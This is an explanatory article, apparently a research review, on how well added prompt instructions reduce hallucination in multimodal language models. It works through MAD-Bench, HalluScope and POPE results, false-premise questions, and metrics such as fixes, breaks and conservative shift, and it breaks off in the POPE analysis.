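# Asking a model to think before it answers: how well prompt instructions reduce hallucination

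## What a deliberation prompt is and how its effect is measured

In research on language models, a hallucination is a statement that the model's input or the known facts do not support. Both text-only chatbots and multimodal models, which take images as well as text, produce them. The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or paragraph to the prompt that tells the model to think step by step, check the question against the picture, or be careful. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals. How much it helps depends on the model and the questions, and the benefit can look very different depending on which metric a paper reports.

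*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of multimodal models by what they contradict. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the picture, as when a model calls apples peaches or gets the shape of a clock wrong. A factuality hallucination contradicts what people know about the world, such as mistaking the Louvre in Paris for the Egyptian pyramids. Inspecting the picture again may help a model correct the fruit error, but it helps less with the Louvre error if the model never learned what the Louvre looks like.

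Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example of the first kind in *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, the Apple paper that introduced the MAD-Bench test. They asked LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, whether there was a cat in a picture, and it correctly answered no. When they asked what colour the cat in the same picture was, it described a cat anyway. The first answer shows that the model could extract the fact it needed, so a prompt might plausibly help here.

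A deceptive question assumes something false, such as "What colour is the cat?" about a picture with no cat. An honest question makes only true assumptions, such as "What colour is the sofa?" about a picture with a sofa. Experiments need both kinds, because an instruction that makes a model suspicious of every question will do well on deceptive questions but badly on honest ones. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, used two models to generate both kinds. One picked out something true about a photograph and wrote a caption around it, and the other then wrote questions that either kept the true detail or replaced it with a false one. In text-only work, according to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent language models handle the simplest deceptive questions easily, and researchers now need subtler ones.

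### Where an instruction can act

A *deliberation prompt* is text added to the question that asks the model to think, check or take care before answering. The model then answers once. An instruction can also come between a draft and the final answer. In that case, the model writes a draft, then poses and answers questions about it, and the user receives only the revised version. A *second look* is a request to check or revise an answer the user already has.

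Timing matters because the model's own words become part of its input. A deliberation prompt acts before the model has made a mistake in its answer. If the model is instead asked to review a draft that wrongly says "the cat is grey", that claim is already in its input, and the model has to contradict it. A finished draft does, however, contain definite claims that the model can check one at a time.

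*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, describes the three ways an intervention can help a model without changing its weights. It can give the model new evidence (for instance, through a search), change how the model uses the evidence it has, or get the model to revise a claim it has already made. An instruction alone can do only the last two.

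### Why added text changes the answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the preceding text. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole answer as the product of its tokens' probabilities. An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but it is part of the preceding text, so it can change every factor in the product.

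As an invented example, suppose a model answering the cat question has a 70% chance of opening with "The cat is" and a 20% chance of opening with "There is no cat". Once it has written "The cat is", it will almost certainly go on to name a colour. An instruction to compare the question with the picture only has to shift the odds between the two openings. Prompts that make the model write out its reasoning work in the same way. If the model first writes "a sofa, a lamp, no animals", those words become input for the rest of the answer.

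Genewein, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make this precise in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, using a setting simple enough to calculate. They trained small networks on flips of coins with every possible bias. After *k* heads in *n* flips, the ideal predictor for such data puts the chance of another head at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Before any flips, that is one half. After a prefix of eight flips with one head, it is 2/10, or 20%, which is right for a coin that lands heads one time in five. A longer prefix of the same kind keeps the prediction steadier as more flips arrive. On this view, a prompt is evidence about which of many learned situations the model is in.

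The coin experiments also show a limit of prompting. When half of the target sequences come from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin, the prefix has to keep both possibilities open and rule out everything between them. Genewein and colleagues found no prefix that did this optimally, but changing the weights could. In their theory, prompting is also limited on tasks that demand behaviour unlike anything in training, though they concede that it is hard to say which tasks those are for a large commercial model.

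In *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) tracked attention, the weighting by which a model draws on different parts of its input, in the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5. When they added an instruction to verify that an object was really visible, the share of attention on the image fell in 29 of the model's 32 layers. Attention shares sum to one, so any extra text takes some from the image, and the researchers claim only an association, not a cause. Still, we can't assume that a model told to look harder at an image does so.

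### What added text cannot supply

In a multimodal model, an image encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers, and a connector converts those into the format the language model takes. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens per picture, while InstructBLIP, another open model, uses 32. Rewording the question cannot recover detail lost in these steps.

*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measured how much visual information is lost at the connector. It ranked each image's nearest neighbours before and after conversion, and the rankings diverged by 40–60%. That alone could mean the information was rearranged rather than lost. As a more direct test, the study also tried to reconstruct the encoder's output for each small patch of the image, and the poorly reconstructed patches helped to explain wrong answers to fine-grained questions.

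The language model can repair some defects in the image encoder's output. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disabled self-attention, the mechanism that lets parts of a picture inform one another, in the last 6, 12, 18 and all 24 layers of an image encoder. The language model could rebuild the high-level meaning that the late layers normally add, but it could not replace some of the basic visual processing in the first six. So a deliberation prompt could probably help with a question about what kind of room a picture shows, but probably not with one about small print on a label that the encoder never registered.

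For factual questions, thinking mainly helps a model recall what it already encoded in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measured the effect of thinking separately for facts that a model had encoded and facts that it had not. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not give directly, but only 5–15% of the facts it had never encoded. Even these smaller gains may not come from memory, since a model can derive a fact from others or get lucky with more varied attempts. Thinking helped most with facts that are hard to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Training a model to think is a much stronger intervention than adding a sentence to its prompt, so these figures are better treated as a generous upper bound on the effect of a prompt than as a prediction of it.

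Elaborate rewording does not overcome this limit. In *Beyond Elicitation*, Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) tested three programs that search automatically for better prompts, using questions that require specialist knowledge. The net gain per step stayed below 20% on the batches the programs were learning from. Writing the missing facts into the prompt did better, by about 6% on average across 15 benchmarks, though the team devised that method and ran the comparison itself. Huang points out that self-checking has the same limit, because a model that verifies its own draft draws on the memory that produced the draft.

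Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through prompts of manageable length. They also prove that a prompt much shorter than the task rarely lets a model succeed where it would fail without the prompt. These theorems describe what can happen in principle and give no estimate of how often a model answers a cat question wrongly.

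### Points, ratios and remaining errors

In a hypothetical test of 100 deceptive questions, a model handles 10 properly without the instruction and 20 with it. The absolute gain is ten percentage points (20% minus 10%), and the relative gain is 100%. It would be fair to report that accuracy doubled, although the model still gets 80 of the 100 questions wrong.

A third figure, the share of errors removed, makes this harder to miss. If accuracy goes from *a* to *b*, the gain in points is *b* − *a*, the relative gain is (*b* − *a*)/*a*, and the share of errors removed is (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). In the invented test there were 90 errors and 80 remain, so the instruction removed 11% of them. The same ten points look quite different on a model that started at 80%:

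| Invented result | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of errors removed | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 10 | 100% | 11% | 80% |
| 80% → 90% | 10 | 12.5% | 50% | 10% |

Relative gain makes improvements look larger for weak models, while the share of errors removed makes them look larger for strong ones. The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the answers.

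### Fixes, breaks and the pull towards "no"

All of these are net figures, so they don't show how many answers the instruction made right and how many it made wrong. Huang and colleagues counted both on yes-or-no questions about objects by comparing each answer with and without the instruction. A *fix* is a wrong answer that the instruction makes right, and a *break* is a right answer that it makes wrong. The net correction is fixes minus breaks. On 100 questions, an instruction with 10 fixes and no breaks has the same net gain, ten percentage points, as one with 40 fixes and 30 breaks.

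Some answers change between runs even without a deliberation prompt, because models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability. Researchers have to either turn this randomness off, as Huang and colleagues did by always taking the most probable token, or repeat the runs often enough to measure how many answers change by chance.

For yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the picture?", papers usually report precision, recall and F1, counting "yes" as the positive answer. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects present that the model says are present. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

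Suppose 50 questions name an object in the picture and 50 name an absent one. At first, the model answers yes for 45 of the present objects and 20 of the absent ones. Precision is 45/65, or 69%, recall is 90% and F1 is 78%. With a cautious instruction, it answers yes for 40 present and 10 absent objects, so precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. Accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. If the instruction only changed answers from yes to no, it made 10 fixes and 5 breaks.

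The model may not have extracted anything more from the picture. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 65% to 50%, and a general push towards "no" on doubtful cases would produce exactly these numbers. A move towards answering "no" or refusing the premise, whatever the picture shows, is called a *conservative shift*. It helps a model that says "yes" too readily and harms one that does not. Huang therefore asks researchers to publish the rate of "yes" answers alongside precision, recall and F1.

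For deceptive questions, rejecting the premise is the counterpart of answering "no", and a model can also err either way, by rejecting honest questions or accepting deceptive ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, 27% of the questions that LLaVA-1.5 rejected were honest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer open model, was more often right when it rejected a question, but 29% of the questions it accepted were deceptive.

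### When an instruction pays

Whether an instruction is worth using therefore depends on what people ask. Let *p* be the share of their questions that are deceptive. Suppose the instruction gains *g* points on deceptive questions and loses *h* points on honest ones, each figure already net of fixes and breaks. Honest questions make up the remaining 1 − *p*, so the change in overall accuracy is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

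This is positive when *pg* is larger than *h* − *ph*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*g* + *h*) > *h*, so the instruction pays only when

*p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

With the invented values *g* = 20 and *h* = 10, the threshold is 10/30, or one third. If half of the questions are deceptive, the instruction raises the score by 10 − 5 = 5 points. If one in ten is deceptive, the score is 7 points lower than with no instruction (2 − 9 = −7). A benchmark made up entirely of deceptive questions has *p* = 1, so it shows the full 20-point gain and cannot detect *h*.

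The rule assumes that *g* and *h* stay the same outside the test, though they could change if the questions are harder or easier. It also leaves out the cost of longer prompts and answers, and treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing a false premise does five times as much harm as wrongly rejecting an honest question, the gain on deceptive questions is multiplied by five. The condition then becomes *p* > *h*/(5*g* + *h*), and the threshold in the example drops from one question in three to one in eleven.

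## A paragraph of checking instructions for misleading picture questions

The question about the colour of an absent cat comes from MAD-Bench, short for Multimodal Deception Benchmark. Qian and colleagues first measured how often such questions mislead multimodal models, then ran the test again with a long paragraph of checking instructions in front of every question. They report that the instructions can double a model's accuracy, but that the scores are still too low to be satisfactory. That description fits some models better than others. One model's accuracy rose from 19% to 82%, another's rose from 10% to 21%, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model of 2023, gained between nine and ten points.

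The study has two versions, the original with 850 questions and a revision with 1,000. GPT-4V is the only model in both versions' before-and-after comparisons. Because the questions differ, scores from the two versions can't be compared.

### Writing and grading the questions

For the 850-question version, Qian and colleagues started from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They gave GPT-4 the captions without the photographs and asked it for questions that would mislead a model in a particular way, for example by naming an absent object or giving the wrong colour. They also wrote 28 questions by hand about mirrors, 3D paintings and photographs with misleading perspective.

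For the 1,000-question version, they showed GPT-4o the picture itself. It had to write a question that mostly agreed with the picture but contained something false, and that a viewer could answer without outside knowledge. They dropped the questions about position and optical tricks and added some about text in pictures. One question asks what kind of recipes are in a cookbook, but the words on the cover show the book is about technology. Another asks for a description of the outdoor setting of an indoor gathering. In both versions, people then checked that each question fitted its category and picture.

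| False premise | 850-question version | 1,000-question version |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | 244 | 778 |
| Wrong number of objects | 188 | 32 |
| Wrong attribute, such as colour | 136 | 24 |
| Wrong setting | 122 | 115 |
| Wrong position | 132 | none |
| Optical trick | 28 | none |
| Misread text | none | 51 |

All ten models in the original study did worse on the position questions than on the test as a whole. GPT-4V got 50% of them right, and LLaVA-1.5 got under 2%. The revised test may therefore be easier partly because it leaves these questions out.

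In the original, GPT-4 graded all the answers except those about optical tricks, which people graded. GPT-4o graded the answers in the revision. The grading prompt includes an explanation of how the question is misleading and examples of good and bad answers, and the grader judges whether the new answer is correct. The researchers checked 500 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and agreed with 97% of GPT-4's and 98% of GPT-4o's. Repeating the evaluation with GPT-4o usually changed a score by less than one point.

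The grader judges only whether the question misled the model, not how helpful the answer is. Accuracy on MAD-Bench therefore measures how often a model rejects false premises, and a model that told every user that the picture did not match the question would score close to 100%.

### Why "what" misleads more than "is there"

Earlier tests mostly used questions beginning with "is", "are" or "can". Qian and colleagues found that strong models handled these fairly easily, so they switched to "what", "how" and "where". Their explanation is that models had seen false yes-or-no questions in training, while the new questions are worded as if the false detail were certain. Yes-or-no questions also make it simpler to object, since a model can just answer "no" to "Is there a cat?", but has to challenge the question's assumption when asked "What colour is the cat?"

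Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measured the difference by asking about the same absent object in both ways. Their test, HalluScope, uses objects that would be plausible in the scene. To find them, the team computes how strongly any two objects *a* and *b* go together:

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of photographs that contain both objects, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the shares that contain each. Suppose tables appear in 10% of photographs, chairs in 20% and both together in 8%. The ratio is 0.08/(0.10 × 0.20) = 4, so tables and chairs appear together four times as often as they would by chance. The team adds up the logarithms of these ratios over every object in a photograph, counting negative values as zero, and picks the absent object with the highest total. For a photograph of a baseball game with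 a bat, a belt and sunglasses, that object was a baseball cap.

The models then answer four questions per photograph. Three ask directly whether an object is there: one that is present, one that is absent and unrelated to the scene, and the plausible absent one. The fourth takes the plausible object for granted, as in asking what logo is on the batter's cap. These are the percentages of correct answers for objects from COCO's own labels:

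| Model | Present object, direct | Unrelated absent object, direct | Plausible absent object, direct | Plausible absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

For at least 48% of the photographs, LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied that an object was there and then accepted a question that assumed it was. The gap between the two kinds of question is smaller for the newer models but remains. Some of it may come from the format, because the direct questions asked for only a yes or no, while the presupposing ones were open. The team also used Qwen2-VL-7B to help decide which objects were absent, which may inflate that model's score on the direct questions.

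The last two columns give a rough idea of how much a checking instruction could help. If the instruction only made a model answer the direct question first, LLaVA-1.5 would probably rise from 6% to about 55%, and Qwen2.5-VL from 65% to about 82%. To improve on that, the instruction would also have to make the direct answer more accurate, but the model's prior knowledge of which things usually appear together interferes with that answer.

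### Four causes of error

Qian and colleagues also read wrong answers and describe four common causes. They illustrate these causes with Ferret, a model that draws boxes around the parts of the picture its answer refers to, which makes it easy to see what went wrong.

Sometimes the model mistakes another object in the picture for the one in the question. Sometimes it treats one object as several and repeats its description as if there were a group. It may also invent details of an object that isn't in the picture, apparently from what it learned in training about such objects. Or it may contradict itself, following the false premise in one sentence and describing what is really in the picture in another.

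The study doesn't measure how often each cause occurs, and Ferret was not tested with the added paragraph. Still, a checking instruction is more likely to help when a model contradicts itself, because the model has already extracted the right fact and only needs to use it. If a model sees one person as two, it will probably count two again when instructed to count.

### The added paragraph

GPT-4 helped to write the paragraph, which is about 240 words long in the revised study. Depending on the model, the researchers put it directly before the question or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's message. It opens by calling the model "a smart agent" that needs to "think step by step". The model should analyse the picture, including any text or symbols in it, and then check the question for consistency with the picture. Six checks follow:

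- Visible elements: identify everything in the picture and compare it with the details in the question.
- Count and quantity: if the question gives a number, "verify this against what can be counted in the image".
- Descriptive accuracy: compare words for colour, shape or size with the objects themselves.
- Context and setting: see whether the setting in the question matches the scene.
- Possible ambiguities: consider whether unclear parts of the picture allow more than one reading.
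- Logical consistency: ask whether the question makes sense given what is happening in the picture.

The paragraph's last instruction is that if the model finds any inconsistency or ambiguity, it should "clarify or rectify it in the response".

The model receives an instruction to reason in steps, a list of things to compare and, in effect, permission to contradict the user. That permission could matter a great deal when a model has detected that the cat is missing but treats the question as a request for a colour.

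The list also closely matches the five categories in the 1,000-question version of the test. It has separate items for absent objects, wrong numbers, wrong attributes and wrong settings, and the opening mentions the fifth category, text. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which kinds of mistake a user's question will contain, and a list that covers the wrong kinds might help less.

Questions about position are a partial exception. None of the six checks mentions position, yet all five models in the 850-question version gained 15 to 25 points on these questions. Assuming the wording did not change much between versions, the paragraph can help with a kind of misleading question that it doesn't mention.

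### How far accuracy rose

The researchers ran the paragraph on five models in each version. The last three columns of this table follow from their scores.

| Model | Without | With | Accuracy multiplied by | Share of errors removed | Still wrong in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *850 questions* | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.42% | 20.56% | 1.97 | 11% | 79 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 15.15% | 23.01% | 1.52 | 9% | 77 |
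| mPLUG-Owl2 | 18.23% | 48.15% | 2.64 | 37% | 52 |
| Gemini-Pro | 21.79% | 48.95% | 2.25 | 35% | 51 |
| GPT-4V | 75.02% | 84.74% | 1.13 | 39% | 15 |
| *1,000 questions* | | | | | |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | 18.69% | 82.25% | 4.40 | 78% | 18 |
| Phi-3-vision | 28.08% | 51.46% | 1.83 | 33% | 49 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7b | 46.53% | 60.64% | 1.30 | 26% | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13b | 49.65% | 68.21% | 1.37 | 37% | 32 |
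| GPT-4V | 82.82% | 92.23% | 1.11 | 55% | 8 |

Accuracy more than doubled for mPLUG-Owl2, Gemini-Pro and MiniCPM. It nearly doubled for LLaVA-1.5, but this is the clearest case of a large ratio with little practical value, since the model still got 79% of questions wrong. GPT-4V has the smallest ratios in the table, but the paragraph of instructions removed more than half of its errors in the revised test.

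With the paragraph, MiniCPM, a small open model, did about as well as GPT-4V did without it. MiniCPM must already have been able to extract most of the relevant facts from the pictures, even though it went along with the misleading questions by default. LLaVA-1.5 started from a similarly low score but gained only ten points. A low starting score is therefore a poor predictor of how much an instruction will help, because the model may not be using what it can see, or it may not see enough.

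The ten results also come from a selection of models. Some models could not take the paragraph, for instance because it was too long for their input, and the original study says that the team tested it only on models that supported and suited the method. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen-VL-Chat, two of the three best models in the revised test, has a score with the paragraph. (The revised abstract credits GPT-4o with 82.82%, but in the results table that score belongs to GPT-4V, and GPT-4o has 82.35%.)

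### Results by type of question

The overall scores weight each category by its number of questions. In the 1,000-question version, 778 questions are about absent objects, so the overall score is mostly a score for absent objects. These are the changes in points for each type:

| Model | Absent object | Wrong setting | Misread text | Wrong number | Wrong attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
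| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | +67.9 | +66.6 | +46.6 | −14.6 | +50.0 | +63.6 |
| Phi-3-vision | +25.3 | +21.7 | +20.0 | −5.8 | +16.7 | +23.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13b | +21.7 | +19.3 | +2.0 | −23.6 | +8.3 | +18.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7b | +15.6 | +15.4 | −8.3 | +4.2 | +18.7 | +14.1 |
| GPT-4V | +10.7 | +9.8 | +2.0 | −10.2 | +4.2 | +9.4 |

If all five types counted equally, GPT-4V would gain about 3 points instead of 9, LLaVA-NeXT about 6 instead of 19, and MiniCPM about 43 instead of 64. Equal weights aren't necessarily better, since they give a lot of influence to two types with about 30 questions each. But the overall gain is a poor estimate for someone whose users mostly ask about numbers or text in pictures.

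Counting got worse for four of the five models, although the paragraph tells them to verify numbers. But there are only 32 counting questions, and judging by the percentages, the researchers seem not to have graded all of them after adding the paragraph. GPT-4V's 41.38% fits 12 correct answers out of 29, compared with 16 out of 31 before. With so few questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 11 to 13 points, if we treat the two runs as independent. Only LLaVA-NeXT's 24-point drop is much larger than that.

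The paragraph helped on the 188 counting questions in the original version. GPT-4V rose from 72% to 82%, Gemini-Pro from 13% to 32% and mPLUG-Owl2 from 8% to 20%. LLaVA-1.5 gained under two points and LLaVA-RLHF lost one. The larger sample deserves more weight, but the two sets differ in more than size, because GPT-4 wrote the earlier questions from captions and GPT-4o wrote the later ones from the pictures.

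Counting may be a special case for another reason. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models prompts that overstated the number of objects, such as a request to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly went along with the prompt as the number of objects grew. This may be because models rely on the text when they are unsure of their own count. If so, an instruction to count again would not make that count more reliable.

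In the original version, LLaVA-RLHF, a variant of LLaVA trained to hallucinate less, also fell from 38% to 22% on the 122 questions about settings, a loss that is hard to attribute to chance. Its overall score still rose by eight points because it gained 20 points on absent objects. GPT-4V gained less than two points on absent objects in that version, and most of its improvement came from position, attributes and counting. In the revised version, it gained almost 11 points on absent objects. The type of question that benefits most can therefore change with the set of questions, even for one model.

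### Whether the checklist caused the gains

The added paragraph changed the answers, since it is the only difference between the two runs and gains of 20 or 60 points on hundreds of questions are too large to be noise. It is less clear why it changed them, or whether the models became more reliable overall.

The most important gap is that the researchers did not test the paragraph on questions that were not misleading. Without those results, we cannot apply the break-even rule or tell whether a model has started to check the picture or has merely become more likely to reject what any question assumes.

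The results by type give some indirect evidence that MiniCPM wasn't rejecting every premise. A general tendency to do that, which would be a conservative shift, should raise the score in all categories, but MiniCPM gained 68 points on absent objects while its counting score fell. It may instead have started to check whether the named object was there, which wouldn't catch a question that mentions two figures when the picture shows one. With about 30 counting questions this is only a hint, and it doesn't show how MiniCPM would treat a question with a true premise about something small or half-hidden.

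Training a model to reject false premises can also make it reject many true ones. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of answers to prefer the one that matched the picture more closely. Its accuracy on the presupposing questions in HalluScope rose from 6% to 84%. They also tested it on CP-Bench, which has 750 questions with false premises and 750 with true ones. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 accepted every true premise but rejected fewer than 1% of the false ones. After training, it rejected 71% of the false premises but accepted only 76% of the true ones.

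By the break-even rule, a gain of 71 points and a loss of 24 give a net benefit only if more than about a quarter of users' questions are deceptive. Qwen2-VL-7B had a similar trade-off, losing 13 to 18 points on questions with true premises, depending on the training method. A paragraph in the prompt may have smaller side effects than training, but MAD-Bench could not have revealed them.

The researchers also did not compare the paragraph with filler text of the same length. Any 240 words in front of a question can change the answer a little, if only because they move the question further from the start of the input. Filler seems unlikely to lift MiniCPM from 19% to 82%, but it could plausibly produce smaller effects, such as the two points that GPT-4V gained on absent objects in the original version.

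They also did not remove parts of the paragraph to find out which ones matter. The gain might come from the step-by-step reasoning, the checklist or the closing permission to correct the question. If the last sentence produces most of the gain, a ten-word prompt could replace the 240-word one. If the gain comes mostly from the checklist, the results depend on how well its items match the traps.

Reasoning in steps may not be enough. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, on a different set of questions about objects. It did not protect the models from hallucinating, and the four best ones hallucinated more with it. The MAD-Bench paragraph also contains the words "think step by step", but it then specifies what the model should think about.

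Qian and colleagues present the paragraph as evidence that a little effort can help. They note that they did not optimise it, so it doesn't show the most a prompt could achieve. This caveat is fair, but it applies only to the paragraph's benefits. A better paragraph might well help more on deceptive questions, and it would still need testing on honest ones.

### Newer models and other defences

The models tested on MAD-Bench date from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies use their own questions, so we can't infer from them how a current model would score on MAD-Bench, but they show that false premises in picture questions still mislead models.

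*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, among them GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations of ten questions about one picture. The first three questions describe an object correctly, and the other seven repeat one mistake, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the models corrected the mistake in about 56% of answers when it concerned the object's identity, 41% when it concerned an attribute and 15% when it concerned location. The gap between identity and attribute disappeared with other wordings, but the low rate for location largely persisted. Models also had difficulty with position in MAD-Bench.

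These percentages are not accuracy scores, and Ma and colleagues don't count a missing correction as an error. When they asked about "the bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it seemed to be at a station platform, which is a sensible answer if the user obviously means the train. MAD-Bench would have graded that answer as wrong. Correcting every such slip may make a model tiresome without making it more truthful, and how much it should correct depends on whether the mistake matters to the user. For example, getting the train's colour wrong is harmless when the user is asking about the platform but matters when they are asking which train to board.

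On the three correct questions at the start of the same experiment, the models raised a false objection only about 1% of the time, even without any instruction to be careful. A deliberation prompt has almost no room to improve on that baseline and could make it worse.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It pairs each of 258 photographs with an absent object that looks like something in the picture. For example, one photograph shows a newspaper, and the question is whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half. Ten recent models averaged 97% when asked whether the real object was there and 78% when asked directly about the lookalike. They averaged 73% when a question presupposed some other absent object and 44% when it presupposed the lookalike. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored 75% on this last kind of question, and the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 2%.

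Wang and colleagues also tested five of the models with and without a mode that has them reason at length before answering. With the mode on, accuracy on the presupposed lookalikes fell for all five, from 61% to 40% on average, and Qwen3.5-Plus dropped from 75% to 37%. On other absent objects, four of the five did worse and one improved.

There are a few reasons to be careful with this striking result. Two of the five comparisons are between separately trained versions of a model, so they differ in more than reasoning. The questions often offer only two options, such as left or right, which pushes a model towards choosing one. Grading is also difficult because some answers first deny that the object is there and then give a position for its lookalike. When a second, stricter grader regraded the answers given without reasoning, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the presupposed lookalikes fell from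 69% to 54%. Wang and colleagues report no such check for the answers given with reasoning. A general bias in the grader could hardly explain a drop as large as Qwen3.5-Plus's, but the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

Most of the defences in these newer studies involve more than changing the prompt. Khayatan and colleagues tried a training-free method in which the model compares its predictions for the real picture with those for a blurred or noisy copy and favours words that depend on the real one. On presupposed objects, it raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 5.9% to 7.7% and Qwen2-VL's from 58.0% to 58.4%, far smaller gains than training produced. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports that switching off a small set of attention heads, the units that compute a model's attention, cut this kind of error by at least 40% in three models, but this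 requires access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues, who sort false premises into thirteen subtypes by the ability needed to spot them, also improved their models through training.

In one reasoning trace that Wang and colleagues published, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, in a picture with no licence plate. The model wrote that it was confident there was no plate. It then concluded that it had to answer anyway, looked for a sign that the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answered "right". An instruction to look more carefully would not have helped, because the model had already detected that the plate was missing. It needed an instruction on what to do next, like the last line of the MAD-Bench paragraph, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

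## Verification prompts on yes-or-no questions about objects

Unlike in MAD-Bench, half of the questions in the test Huang and colleagues used are about objects that are in the picture. Telling LLaVA-1.5 to verify the object raised its score on the hardest questions and slightly lowered it on the easiest. This was mostly because the model said "yes" less often, and there is little sign that it got better at recognising objects.

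### The POPE test

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced the test, Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation or POPE, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 COCO photographs and asked six questions about each, all worded like "Is there a car in the image?" Three of the six name an object that is present and three name an absent one. POPE has three versions, called splits, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

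- Random: any of COCO's 80 types of object that are not in the picture.
- Popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with what is in the picture, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a computer mouse.

A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Several early models nearly did this. The first version of LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and had an F1 of 67%. InstructBLIP did best, with an F1 of 89% on the random split and 78% on the adversarial split.

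### Two models and two instructions

Huang and colleagues tested two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about seven billion parameters. Their prompt for LLaVA-1.5 was a short paragraph that described the model as a precise describer of visual content. It instructed the model to verify in its mind, "Can I ACTUALLY see this object in the image?", to answer yes only if the object was clearly visible, and not to guess or infer. Their prompt for InstructBLIP was "Be careful."

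The longer instruction sets a condition only for answering "yes". A model that followed it literally would answer "no" about a half-hidden object even if its best estimate was that the object was there. We should therefore expect a model that follows the instruction to answer "yes" less often, whether or not it checks anything. The models also had at most ten tokens for each answer, too few to write out a check first.

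The two models received different instructions, so a difference between their results could come from either the model or the wording. Only for LLaVA-1.5 did the researchers publish both the wrong answers that the prompt corrected and the right answers that it made wrong.

### Why fixes grow and breaks do not

These are the effects of adding the instruction to every question:

| Split | Questions | Fixes | Breaks | Net | Change in share of "yes" answers | Change in F1 |
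|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,910 | 88 | 89 | −1 | −6.4 points | −0.7 points |
| Popular | 3,000 | 113 | 91 | +22 | −5.4 points | −0.2 points |
| Adversarial | 3,000 | 198 | 92 | +106 | −8.8 points | +1.8 points |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the instruction carries about the same risk of new errors however hard the questions are. But POPE's design offers a simpler explanation. As Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*, their recheck of the test's labels, the three splits use the same photographs and the same 1,500 questions about present objects, so they differ only in the questions about absent objects.

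On the adversarial split, the instruction lowered recall from 89.6% to 83.6%, a net loss of 90 correct answers about present objects. There were only 92 breaks in total, so nearly all of them must have been on the shared questions about present objects. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question. The three counts of about 90 therefore probably cover the same questions, so we can't use them to judge how breaks vary with difficulty.

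Fixes are almost all on absent objects, where the model had wrongly said "yes". We can work out how many of these false alarms there were from the published scores. If *h* is the number of correct "yes" answers and *f* the number of false alarms, then

F1 = 2*h*/(*h* + *f* + 1,500).

A recall of 89.6% means that *h* was 1,344 before the instruction, and 83.6% means that it was 1,254 afterwards. Assuming that recall was the same on all three splits, as it should be when the questions are the same, the F1 scores give these numbers of false alarms:

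| Split | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 67 | 57% |
| Popular | 267 | 155 | 42% |
| Adversarial | 475 | 279 | 41% |

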